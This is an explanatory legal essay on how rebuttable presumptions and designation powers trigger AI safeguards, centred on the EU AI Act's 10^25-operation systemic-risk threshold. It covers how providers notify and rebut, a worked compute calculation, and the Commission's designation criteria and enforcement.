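# Rebuttable presumptions and designation powers as triggers for AI safeguards

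## What a rebuttable presumption and a designation power do

A law that applies extra safeguards to only some AI models, platforms or financial firms needs a trigger, a legal condition that brings the safeguards into force. The simplest trigger is a fixed threshold, under which the safeguards apply to every model or firm that crosses a set number and to no others. Some laws are less rigid and use a rebuttable presumption, under which the safeguards apply to a model or firm that crosses the number unless the developer or firm shows that they should not. A designation power lets a regulator decide to apply the safeguards to a specific model or firm, even one that never reached the number. A hybrid trigger combines a number with a rebuttable presumption, a designation power, or both.

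The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, uses both devices. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Act presumes that a general-purpose model (roughly, one that can do a wide range of tasks) carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission may designate other models on broader criteria. Providers of these models must evaluate them, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. In the United States, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of financial regulators, can designate nonbank firms for supervision by the Federal Reserve. In finance, systemic risk is the danger that trouble at one institution spreads to others and harms the wider economy, whereas in the AI Act the phrase covers large-scale harm,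 for instance to public health, safety or fundamental rights, that stems from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long described the choice between a number and a judgment as a choice between a rule and a standard. A rule's content is set before anyone acts, as in "a developer must get an outside evaluation for any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train." A standard states the concern and leaves a regulator or judge to decide afterwards what it requires, as in "a developer must get an outside evaluation for any model that could seriously endanger the public."

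*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares rules and standards by who pays to work out what the law requires, and when. A rule usually costs more to create because the lawmaker has to work out its content in advance. A standard costs less to write but more to apply, because people deciding how to act have to guess at its meaning or pay someone to guess for them, and an adjudicator then has to decide what it requires in the case at hand. People are also more likely to act on a rule whose demands they can find out cheaply than on a standard whose content is decided only after they have acted.

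How often the question will come up therefore matters a good deal, because writing a rule takes effort once, while applying a standard takes effort in every case. The number of cases is hard to predict for AI models. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) forecast how many models would have passed 10^25 operations at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Their forecasts ranged from 25 models to 2,007. A regulator could perhaps look at 25 models individually, but not 2,007.

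Rules are often criticized as over-inclusive, when they catch cases that do not need the safeguards, or under-inclusive, when they miss cases that do. Kaplow separates this problem from the timing question, since both rules and standards can be simple or complicated. A lawmaker who thinks a single compute threshold fits badly could write a more detailed rule, with separate thresholds for categories such as image models or models with many users. But someone would then have to foresee all those cases. A hybrid trigger avoids that work by keeping the rule simple and applying a standard only when someone disputes the result.

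### Presumptions and the burden of proof

A presumption is the legal device that lets somebody dispute the result. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Article III. Presumptions*, part of the state's rules of evidence, defines a presumption as a rebuttable assumption of fact that the law requires a court to make from another established fact. For example, if a sender shows that she properly addressed and posted a letter, a court will commonly presume that it arrived until the addressee shows that it did not. Unlike an inference, which a court may choose whether to draw, a presumption binds the court until contrary evidence comes in.

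No evidence, however strong, can rebut a conclusive presumption. The Hawaii rules do not classify this as a presumption, while FindLaw's *Presumption* treats it as one type, also called an irrebuttable presumption. The label makes no practical difference. A fixed threshold has the same effect, because once a model or firm exceeds it, evidence of harmlessness does not change whether the safeguards apply.

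It is harder to say how much a *rebuttable* presumption helps the party it favors, because the burden of proof has two parts. The burden of production is the duty to put forward some evidence. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose a developer's model has crossed a compute threshold, and the developer submits test results showing that the model performs well below the leading ones. Those results might be enough to remove the presumption, so that the regulator must prove the danger as if the threshold did not exist. Or the presumption might stay in place until the developer persuades the regulator.

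In *More on Presumptions and Burdens of Proof*, Prakken and Sartor report that some writers think counterarguments nullify a presumption, while others object that this makes presumptions too weak. Prakken and Sartor themselves argue that the disagreement is largely not about logic. If they are right, the word "presumption" does not settle the question, and a legislature that wants a particular result should state it in the statute.

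The standard of proof, which is how convincing the evidence has to be, is set separately. A law that puts the burden of persuasion on the developer can require only that the developer's account be more likely than not, or it can require something close to certainty. Two laws with the same numerical threshold can therefore differ greatly in how many firms manage to rebut the presumption.

### The merger presumption of 1963

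The classic American example has all of these pieces, and judges created it. Section 7 of the Clayton Act, an antitrust statute, forbids mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". That is a standard, and applying it means predicting how a market will behave after a merger. In *U. S. v. Philadelphia Nat. Bank* (1963), the government was trying to stop two Philadelphia banks from merging. The U.S. Supreme Court gave three reasons for simplifying the test: the relevant economic data were "both complex and elusive", businesses could not plan sensibly without some confidence about which mergers were legal, and an overly broad economic inquiry could defeat what Congress wanted.

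The simplified test was a presumption. If a merger creates a firm with an undue share of the market and significantly increases concentration, a court must block it unless there is evidence "clearly showing" that the merger is unlikely to harm competition. The word "clearly" sets a demanding standard of proof. The antitrust course text *Horizontal Mergers* describes this as a way for the plaintiff to make a prima facie case, one good enough to win if the other side has no answer. The government no longer had to begin with elaborate proof of how the market worked.

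The merged bank would have held at least 30% of commercial banking in the four-county Philadelphia area, and the combined share of the two largest banks would have risen from about 44% to 59%. The banks tried to rebut the presumption, but they lost. The U.S. Supreme Court gave little weight to bank officers' testimony that competition was vigorous and would stay that way, because the witnesses offered no concrete reasons. The banks also pointed out that unhappy customers could go to 40 other banks in the area. The Court replied that customers have some alternative in every case short of monopoly, so accepting this argument would allow almost any merger.

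The 30% figure depended on a judgment about how to define the market, because the true market differed by customer. Large borrowers could bank in other cities, while very small ones were mostly limited to their own neighborhood. The Court chose the four counties as a "workable compromise" and then adjusted the banks' share downward to be safe. It left open how small a share could still trigger the presumption against a merger, though scholars had suggested 20% and 25%. It added in a footnote that a share below 30% raises no inference that a merger is lawful, so the government could still challenge such a merger, but without the presumption.

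### Training compute as the number

For AI models the number is usually training compute, the total count of arithmetic operations used to train the model. It is usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), which should not be confused with a processor's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 operations would take roughly 53,000 such chips a week, and in practice it would take more chips because they never run at full speed throughout.

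Nobody has to count the operations one by one. For the common kind of large language model a simple estimate works:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numerical values inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (the word fragments that make up the training text). Erben and colleagues explain that the 6 is the number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. The "forward pass", which processes the token, takes about two, and the "backward pass", which works out how each parameter should change, takes about four.

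One of the European Commission's worked examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of the AI Act's threshold. For a much larger model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation, a gap of about 6%. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters on any given token, P includes only the active parameters.

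The alternative is to estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time in seconds, the chips' peak speed and the fraction of that speed achieved. The Commission accepts either method and asks for an estimate that is, in the provider's best judgment, accurate to within 30%. When Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models with published details, the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. That difference doesn't matter for a model at ten times the threshold, but the choice of method could determine whether a model close to the threshold exceeds it.

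As with market share, someone has to decide what to count. The AI Act refers to *cumulative* compute, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and the generation of synthetic training data. If a developer generates 100 synthetic examples and trains on the best 10, the European Commission wants the compute for all 100 counted, unless the data are publicly accessible. Safety testing and failed experiments are excluded. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only the main training run, partly because developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly and would have to keep re-measuring. They also thought the extra compute was too small to matter, usually around 1% of the main run. That second reason is weaker now, because a year later Erben and colleagues (Heim among them) put later-stage training at about 20% of the budget for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

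Training compute is useful to a legislator worried about what models can do, mainly because it is available early. A developer can estimate it before training starts, so the safeguards can apply before a dangerous model exists. It is also easy to calculate, and outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without seeing the developer's secrets. Because compute rises with cost, using it as the trigger keeps small developers out of scope. Heim and Koessler concede that direct tests of capability are better guides to risk, but these tests are much harder to carry out and come too late to serve as a first filter. User numbers also come too late, since they do not exist before release.

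Across many models, more compute goes with better prediction of the next token, which tends to go with more capability, but the link between compute and capability is loose. The AI Act's presumption requires a larger inference, from compute to "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these, in the wording reproduced in Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*, as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for any given ability, and work done after the main training run can improve a model substantially with little extra compute. Erben and colleagues cite a small model that went from 45% to 68% on a test of school mathematics with about 2% extra compute.

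### Opposite errors

When a threshold is only loosely linked to the property it stands in for, it catches some models it shouldn't and misses some it should. Rebuttal corrects the first error and designation the second. The European Commission's guidance on a preliminary question, whether a model is general-purpose, illustrates both errors on a small scale. Its indicative test is whether the model took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or generate images or video from text. A model that took 10^24 operations to train but can only read text aloud passes this test, but its developer can argue that it is not general-purpose because it does one narrow task. Under the guidance, a model that falls short of the test is still general-purpose if, exceptionally, it is competent across a wide range of tasks.

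In a hybrid trigger, rebuttal helps only with over-inclusion, because it releases models that the presumption already covers. Designation helps with under-inclusion. Heim and Koessler estimate that finishing techniques can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. A model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations, which is below the AI Act's threshold, might then perform like one trained with 10^25 or even 4 × 10^25. Rebuttal cannot bring that model under the safeguards, so a regulator would have to designate it.

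If a law relies only on a fixed threshold, lowering it to catch more dangerous models also catches more harmless ones, and raising it to spare harmless models misses more dangerous ones. A workable rebuttal makes a low threshold more tolerable because developers can get harmless models exempted, while a workable designation power lets a regulator add dangerous models that fall below a high one. Heim and Koessler take a similar view when they call compute an "initial filter" and say that developers should be able to drop precautions that turn out to be unnecessary.

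Both devices bring back some of the problems that the numerical threshold was meant to avoid. A developer above the threshold has to decide whether to pay for evidence to rebut the presumption and wait for a ruling. A developer below it cannot be sure that the safeguards will not apply to it. How much predictability is lost depends on how often anyone uses the devices, which depends heavily on the burden and standard of proof.

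Developers also have a reason to correct one kind of error but not the other. A developer whose model is covered by mistake knows its own model, bears the burden of the mistake, and will come forward if it has a realistic chance of success. A developer whose dangerous model falls below the threshold has a strong reason to keep quiet. The regulator may not know that the model deserves attention, or even that it exists, and it cannot use a designation power until it finds out.

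## The EU AI Act's presumption at 10^25 operations and how a developer can rebut it

Companies often don't disclose how much compute they used to train a model, so a regulator that relies on a compute threshold needs a way to learn which models have crossed it. The AI Act requires providers to report their own models that cross the threshold. A provider is the company or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A provider that thinks its model does not need the extra safeguards must argue this in the same report.

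### From the threshold to the Commission's decision

According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose AI model can be classified as having systemic risk in two ways. Under Article 51(1)(a), a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has these capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 operations, so the Commission doesn't have to test the model or show that it is dangerous. Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, even if it is below that threshold.

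The provider must then notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" (Article 52(1), European Commission, *Article 52*). The two weeks run from the moment the provider knows that the model will cross the threshold, which may be before it does. According to Recital 112, in the Act's explanatory preamble, developers can know the total before training ends because they plan large training runs and set aside the compute in advance (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 112*). Early notice matters most for models that developers intend to release openly, since safeguards are harder to add after release.

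In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission says that a provider should estimate cumulative compute before the main training run begins and notify the Commission then if the estimate is above the threshold. Otherwise, the provider should keep tracking its compute during training and for as long as the model is in use, because later training counts too. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and describe how the provider reached it.

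If a provider fails to notify the Commission and the Commission finds out, it can still designate the model and fine the provider. The extra duties then apply from the date the model met the condition in Article 51(1)(a), so waiting gives the provider no legal advantage.

Article 52(2) lets the provider present arguments against the classification "with its notification". If the model was classified through the presumption, Article 52 gives the provider no later opportunity to contest it. The article's reassessment procedure covers only models that the Commission designated on its own judgment. Under Article 52(3), the Commission must reject the arguments if they are not "sufficiently substantiated" and the provider has failed to demonstrate that the model presents no systemic risk. According to the guidelines, the Commission must first send the provider a draft decision, hear its response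 and give it access to the file. It must also give reasons, whether it accepts or rejects the arguments. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision.

The provider therefore bears the burden of proof at nearly every step. It has to work out the compute, report it and produce the evidence for an exemption. If the evidence falls short, the model remains classified as having systemic risk. The Commission has to establish the facts itself only when a provider has failed to report.

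The European Commission's position is that filing arguments does not suspend the extra duties, which apply from the moment the model meets the condition. Even if the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end only from the day the provider learns of the decision, so a provider with a good case still has to carry them out while it waits.

If the Commission accepts a rebuttal, the provider must still meet the ordinary duties for general-purpose models, such as having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. Providers of free, open-source models benefit somewhat more, because they can again use exemptions from some documentation duties, which the Act denies to models with systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the decision turns out to have relied on misleading or seriously incomplete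 information. The Commission can then reverse its decision, and it can also designate the model later on other grounds.

### What the provider has to disprove

The presumption and the rebuttal do not quite match. A model that crosses the threshold is presumed to have high-impact *capabilities*. But to rebut the presumption under Article 52(2), the provider has to show that "exceptionally, although it meets that requirement", the model presents no systemic *risks* because of its specific characteristics. Taken literally, this describes a provider that accepts that its model is among the most capable but denies that it poses systemic risks. A provider with a mediocre model would want to argue instead that the model never had high-impact capabilities.

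The recital adds to the confusion because, in the wording that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a model that meets the threshold should be presumed to have systemic risk, with no intermediate step about its capabilities. If Article 51(2) used this wording, the presumption and the rebuttal would both concern systemic risk.

The Act defines systemic risk as covering only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, so the European Commission reasons that a model without those capabilities cannot present systemic risk. A provider can therefore rebut the presumption by showing that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission's guidelines also leave room for a provider to argue that a model among the most advanced still presents no systemic risk, but the Commission will not accept existing or planned safeguards as grounds for that argument.

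In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, legal scholars Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) interpret the same text partly differently, arguing that high-impact capabilities are necessary for classification but not sufficient. The definition also requires a significant risk, for example to public health or fundamental rights, that can spread at scale through the products and services built on the model. If capability alone were enough, they point out, every leading model would be classified as posing systemic risk, even one that posed none because it had "near-perfect guardrails".

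That is almost exactly the argument the Commission refuses to accept. The wording of Article 52(2) doesn't settle the matter, since a model's trained habit of refusing dangerous requests could well be one of its "specific characteristics". But the Commission has the better practical argument. Keeping safeguards in place is one of the duties that come with the classification. If good safeguards were enough to exempt a model, its provider would no longer have that duty, and the safeguards that justified the exemption could disappear soon after the Commission granted it.

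It is hard to think of a highly capable general-purpose model that would still qualify, and the guidelines give no example. Limited reach would probably not be enough, since the definition also covers risks that are significant because of their foreseeable effects on safety or society. Most rebuttals would therefore have to be about capability. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

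### How strong the evidence has to be

The European Commission will assess whether the provider has presented arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. This standard is awkward because calling something into question is less than disproving it, while "manifestly" suggests that ordinary doubt is not enough. Article 52(3) instead refers to whether the provider was able to "demonstrate" the absence of systemic risk. It also combines two conditions for rejection, poor substantiation and a failure to demonstrate, and leaves unclear what should happen to a well-documented case that raises serious doubt without proving that systemic risk is absent. EU courts have interpreted wording similar to "manifestly calling into question" in the Digital Markets Act, which gives some guide to how they might read the phrase here.

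Under either wording, submitting some contrary evidence is not enough to end the presumption. The guidelines place the "burden of adducing evidence" on the provider. That phrase alone could mean only the burden of production, but read together with Article 52(3), it looks more like a burden of persuasion as well.

The Commission expects a provider that disputes its model's capabilities to submit what it knows about them, including benchmark results (scores on standard tests). If the model is unfinished, the provider can submit forecasts, for example from a scaling analysis that extrapolates from smaller training runs. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that affects capability:

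- the model's architecture and number of parameters
- the amount of training data and how the provider selected and processed it
- the training techniques
- the types of input and output the model can handle
- the tools it is likely to use, and how much text it can take in at once

When a provider tries to rebut the presumption, the Commission will consider how far the model's training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, so a provider that has barely crossed the threshold starts from a better position than one at ten times the threshold.

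The European Commission judges "high-impact capabilities" against the most advanced models at the time of notification, not against a fixed level. As the leading models improve, a model of a given ability falls further behind them, while the threshold stays at 10^25 operations until someone changes it. A rebuttal that would have failed in 2025 could therefore succeed in 2027 with the same test scores.

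Hacker and colleagues call this a "moving target problem". A model can lose its classification because competitors have released better ones, even though its own risks and uses have not changed. If progress stalls, it becomes unclear which models count as the most advanced. Also, because a provider files its arguments with its notification, Article 52 contains no express procedure for a model that was at the frontier when its provider reported it but has since fallen behind.

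### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a language model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, the main training run takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, which is 10% below the threshold.

To make the model better at mathematics, the developer then has it write 3 trillion tokens of solutions and trains it further on the better half. Writing the solutions takes about two operations per parameter for each token, because it requires only forward passes, while training on them takes the full six.

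| Activity | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Writing 3 trillion tokens of solutions | 2 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^12 | 0.6 × 10^24 |
| Training on the best 1.5 trillion | 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^12 | 0.9 × 10^24 |
| Total | | 10.5 × 10^24 |

The later work adds 1.5 × 10^24 operations, bringing the model's total to 1.05 × 10^25, just over the threshold. The model crosses it only because the European Commission's rule counts compute used to generate non-public synthetic data. Without the compute used to write the solutions, the total would be 9.9 × 10^24 and the presumption would not apply.

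The developer can leave out any compute it used to train a separate "reward model" to grade the solutions. If it had used distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate a "parent" model, it could also leave out the compute used to train the parent. But if it had built its model by merging the weights (the trained parameters) of existing models, it would have to include the compute used to produce those weights. Every operation counts equally, even if it uses less precise arithmetic.

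The estimate is allowed an error of 30%, so the true total could be anywhere from about 7.4 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25. A developer this close to the threshold might in good faith report a model that is below it, or fail to report one that is above it.

#### When the notice is due

If the developer planned both stages from the start, its estimate before the main run would already be above 10^25. It would have to notify the Commission within two weeks, possibly months before the model existed. If it planned only the main run, it would not have to give notice at first. Suppose it decides on 1 March to add the mathematics training, and can see that this will take the total over the threshold. The notice is due by 15 March, even if the model won't exceed the threshold until April.

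The notice would report 1.1 × 10^25 operations, rounded to two significant figures, and explain the calculation. It would also have to contain the rebuttal.

#### The rebuttal

By March the developer has a model it can test. Suppose it runs the model on widely used benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science, and the model trails the leading models by a wide margin on all of them. The developer presents these results alongside those models' published scores. It adds a forecast of how much the mathematics training will help, since the Commission needs to know about the finished model as well as the current one. It can also point out that its compute is only 5% above the threshold.

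This would be a reasonable case, but it might not succeed. The guidelines name no benchmarks and do not specify how far behind the leaders a model has to be, or whether a model qualifies if it is weak overall but matches the leaders in one area, such as programming. The Commission might also ask how the model performs with a search engine or the ability to run code, because tools can greatly improve a weak model's performance. Evidence that the model reliably refuses to help with weapons would not exempt it, but if the rebuttal failed, the developer could count those refusals toward its duty to mitigate risks.

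If the model crosses the threshold on 10 April and the Commission accepts the developer's arguments on 1 June, the developer has the extra duties between those dates. It might never have had them if the Commission had decided before 10 April, so it has a reason to file early. But a developer that files very early can offer only forecasts, which are presumably less persuasive than test results.

If the developer trains the model further and its scores rise sharply, the developer has to notify the Commission again, because the accepted rebuttal relied on the old scores.

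### Models that someone else modifies

Many companies take an existing model and train it further. The Act does not specify when such a company becomes the provider of a new model, so the European Commission created an indicative test. Under this test, the company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission reasons that a modification of that size probably changes the model's capabilities or risks significantly, in ways that the original provider could not have foreseen.

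This makes the trigger depend on who does the training. Suppose the developer in the example had released its model after the main run, at 9 × 10^24 operations, and an unrelated company had added the same mathematics training. The company would not have to notify the Commission under the indicative test, because its 1.5 × 10^24 operations are half of the 3 × 10^24 that would make it a provider. If the original developer did the same training itself, it would have to notify the Commission, which treats everything a provider does to its own model after the start of the main run as part of the same model's life.

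If the original model is already in the systemic-risk class and a company's modification passes the one-third mark, the presumption also applies to the modified version. The company then has to notify the Commission and take on the extra duties for that version. If it cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original took, the mark is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. In 2025 the Commission thought that few modifications were large enough to meet the test, but expected the number to grow.

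### How many models are above the threshold

Nobody outside the Commission and the companies has an exact count of the models above the threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 operations to train. It thought another 22 were probably below the threshold but could not confidently rule them out. The list ends around the middle of 2025, so the current number is surely higher.

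Epoch AI rated only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. For models whose developers published too little, it often estimated compute from benchmark scores, whereas the Act infers capability from compute. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error that large could easily put a model on the wrong side of the threshold, which is why the Act has to rely on providers to report themselves.

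Several models on the list are close to the threshold, including Mistral Large and Huawei's Pangu Ultra, both at about 1.1 × 10^25. GPT-4, at about 2.1 × 10^25, was the leading model when OpenAI released it in 2023, but many later models have overtaken it. Models like these are the natural candidates for a rebuttal. Their providers are under little pressure to file one yet, because they have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

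The number of newer models above the threshold will keep rising if developers continue to use more compute. In a separate projection, Epoch AI extrapolated current trends and estimated that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations, ten times the Act's threshold, by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

No provider is publicly known to have filed a rebuttal, and the Commission is not publicly known to have accepted or rejected one, though it has had the power to decide such cases since August 2025. The European Commission's page on the first year, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, mentions the duty to notify, information that the AI Office received and discussions with providers, but no rebuttals. This is weak evidence that none exist. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but it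 may protect trade secrets, and a model might be missing from the list because it is below the threshold, because it was not reported or because its provider successfully rebutted the presumption.

Providers also have good reasons not to attempt a rebuttal. Those with the best models cannot argue that their models are less capable than others. Those somewhat behind would have to tell a regulator that their model is clearly worse than its rivals, which may contradict what they tell customers. And since the duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments, a provider may already have done much of the compliance work by the time its rebuttal succeeds.

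### Changing the number

If the threshold catches too many ordinary models, the European Commission can change it instead of waiting for providers to rebut the presumption one at a time. Article 51(3) provides for this by delegated act, a type of secondary legislation that the Commission adopts under powers granted in a statute. The Commission's text of the article is phrased as a duty. The Commission "shall" adopt such acts when necessary for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art, for instance after improvements in algorithms or hardware, but it has to judge when a change is necessary. It could also add benchmarks or other indicators, and it has mentioned introducing further thresholds alongside the existing one.

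By April 2026, the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Experts and EU governments had urged an update, arguing that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would soon exceed it.

EU lawmakers did not change it either. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, amended the AI Act to simplify its implementation. The European Commission's consolidated text, current to 27 July 2026, marks the passages that the Omnibus added or changed, and none are in Article 51 or Article 52. The threshold, the two-week deadline and the rebuttal procedure have not changed since 2024.

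Rebuttal becomes more important as training runs grow and the threshold stays at 10^25 operations. A higher threshold would exempt the weaker models from the presumption all at once, without any work by their providers, but it would also exempt any model that had reached the frontier with little compute. Under the current threshold, each provider has to make its own case and the Commission has to assess it.

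### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office could engage with providers only informally until 2 August 2026, and could compel them after that date. The AI Office can now demand information, evaluate models, require providers to reduce risks and have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that a provider can be fined just for refusing a request for information.

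The European Commission has said it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and use its formal powers only if those are not enough. But it quickly used one of those powers when the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents providers. The requests went to more than 30 companies, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*.

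Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk were already receiving additional questions about their extra duties at this stage. The AI Office also expected all the companies to have checked for themselves whether their models met the criteria for systemic risk.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes other new arrangements that could help the AI Office catch providers that fail to report. People who work with a provider can use a secure tool to report violations, and an employee is much better placed than an outsider to know how much compute a training run used. Companies that build products on someone else's model also have a reporting channel. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office, and under Article 51 a formal alert from the panel can lead the Commission to designate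 a model.

Checking a provider's claims about capability is harder than checking its arithmetic. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that the AI Office still depends partly on providers' own criteria, including for what "frontier" means. Providers decide which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and the law does not require them to disclose these as decisions. The paper covers safety claims in general, but the problem would be acute in a rebuttal, where the provider benefits from showing that its model is weak. A provider that tested carelessly or stopped early would get lower scores and so a stronger case. The AI Office can run its own evaluations, and Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies, which would make providers' results easier to check.

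## The Commission's power to designate AI models below the threshold

Article 51(1)(b) of the AI Act lets the Commission designate individual highly capable models as systemic-risk models even if they took fewer than 10^25 operations to train. *Recital 111* describes these decisions as a complement to the threshold, for models with equivalent "capabilities or an impact". It adds that people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities better once the model is on the market. A later designation can take account of what users discover after release, which an estimate of training compute cannot reflect.

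To designate a model below the threshold, the Commission has to show that the model is equivalent to those the Act already covers, so weak evidence counts against the Commission, unlike in a rebuttal.

### Two kinds of designation

Article 52 uses "designate" for two decisions. Under Article 52(1), the Commission can designate a model that its provider should have reported, typically one above 10^25 operations. That model already belonged in the systemic-risk class, so the decision enforces the reporting duty that the provider broke.

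Under Article 52(4), the Commission can designate a model that was not in the class before. The provider has broken no rule, and the extra duties begin only when the Commission makes its decision. Providers have a right to request reassessment only for this kind of designation.

A provider may have to notify the European Commission of a model below the compute threshold, because the duty to notify depends on high-impact capabilities and the threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them. According to the Commission's summary of Article 52, which is not legally binding, providers should notify when a model meets the compute threshold *or* has high-impact capabilities. On this reading, a provider should report a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP if it matches the best in the world, without waiting for a designation. But the Commission would have to prove the model's capabilities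 before it could penalize the provider for not reporting it.

### The criteria in Annex XIII

To designate a model under Article 52(4), the Commission must take into account the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, as reproduced in DATUREX's *Annex XIII*. Most combine a countable element with one that requires judgment.

| Criterion | Countable part | Part that calls for judgment |
|---|---|---|
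| (a) Parameters | Their number | How much size matters for this kind of model |
| (b) Training data | Size in tokens | Quality |
| (c) Training compute | Operations, or estimated cost, time or energy | Which estimate to trust |
| (d) Inputs and outputs | The types of data the model handles | What counts as state of the art for each type |
| (e) Capabilities | Benchmark scores, number of tasks | Autonomy, adaptability and the choice of tests |
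| (f) Reach | Registered business users in the EU | Whether the effect on the EU market is high |
| (g) End users | Number of registered end users | How many are enough |

The criteria that are easiest to measure, which are parameters, tokens and operations, are the least informative. They describe what went into a model, and the Commission needs this power for models that can do more than one would expect from those figures. Criterion (e) comes closest to measuring what a model can do. The Commission writes in its answers to common questions about the Act that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" in a designation. Much of the evidence on capability comes from providers, who choose their own tests. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of those choices, which would at least let the AI Office see where two providers' results are not comparable.

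Under criterion (f), the Act also presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, according to Springlex's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models*. Reaching that number satisfies only this criterion and does not by itself put the model in the systemic-risk class. User counts are a poor measure of reach for models that anyone can download, since people who run a model on their own machines may never register with its provider.

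The annex does not weight the criteria. Under the recital, designation should be based on an "overall assessment", so a model could qualify without scoring highly on all seven. The Commission can specify or update the criteria by delegated act, as it can with the compute threshold.

It is unclear whether the Commission could designate a mediocre model just because it is very widely used. The recital suggests that it could, because it treats significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. The Act's definition of systemic risk suggests that it could not, because it covers only risks specific to those capabilities. Hacker and colleagues conclude that Annex XIII, despite its longer list of criteria, remains tied to the "most advanced" models. They think the prevailing reading of the definition counts a risk only if it is significantly greater in the most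 advanced models than in weaker ones. They regret this, citing the use of ordinary image models to make fake sexual images. A provider designated on reach alone would have a good argument in court, because a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel can send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions in Article 51. Article 52(4) mentions only the first kind of alert, but this probably matters little because the Commission could respond to the second kind by acting on its own initiative.

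*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least a simple majority of the panel, currently 31 of 60 members, to vote for an alert. The alert must give the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. Once it is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model or request measures from the provider. If it decides to do none of these, it must close the alert. There is no deadline, however, for designating a model.

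A third of the panel's members must support any request for information from a provider, and the AI Office can still refuse it. Members can start preparing an alert without being asked, but the regulation provides payment only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. The panel can therefore alert the Commission to a model it has overlooked only if some members work unpaid and 31 members agree.

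### The provider's rights

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles a person to be heard before an EU body takes an individual decision that would harm them. This right applies to designations, although Article 52 does not mention a hearing. The Commission would presumably follow the same steps as for a rejected rebuttal.

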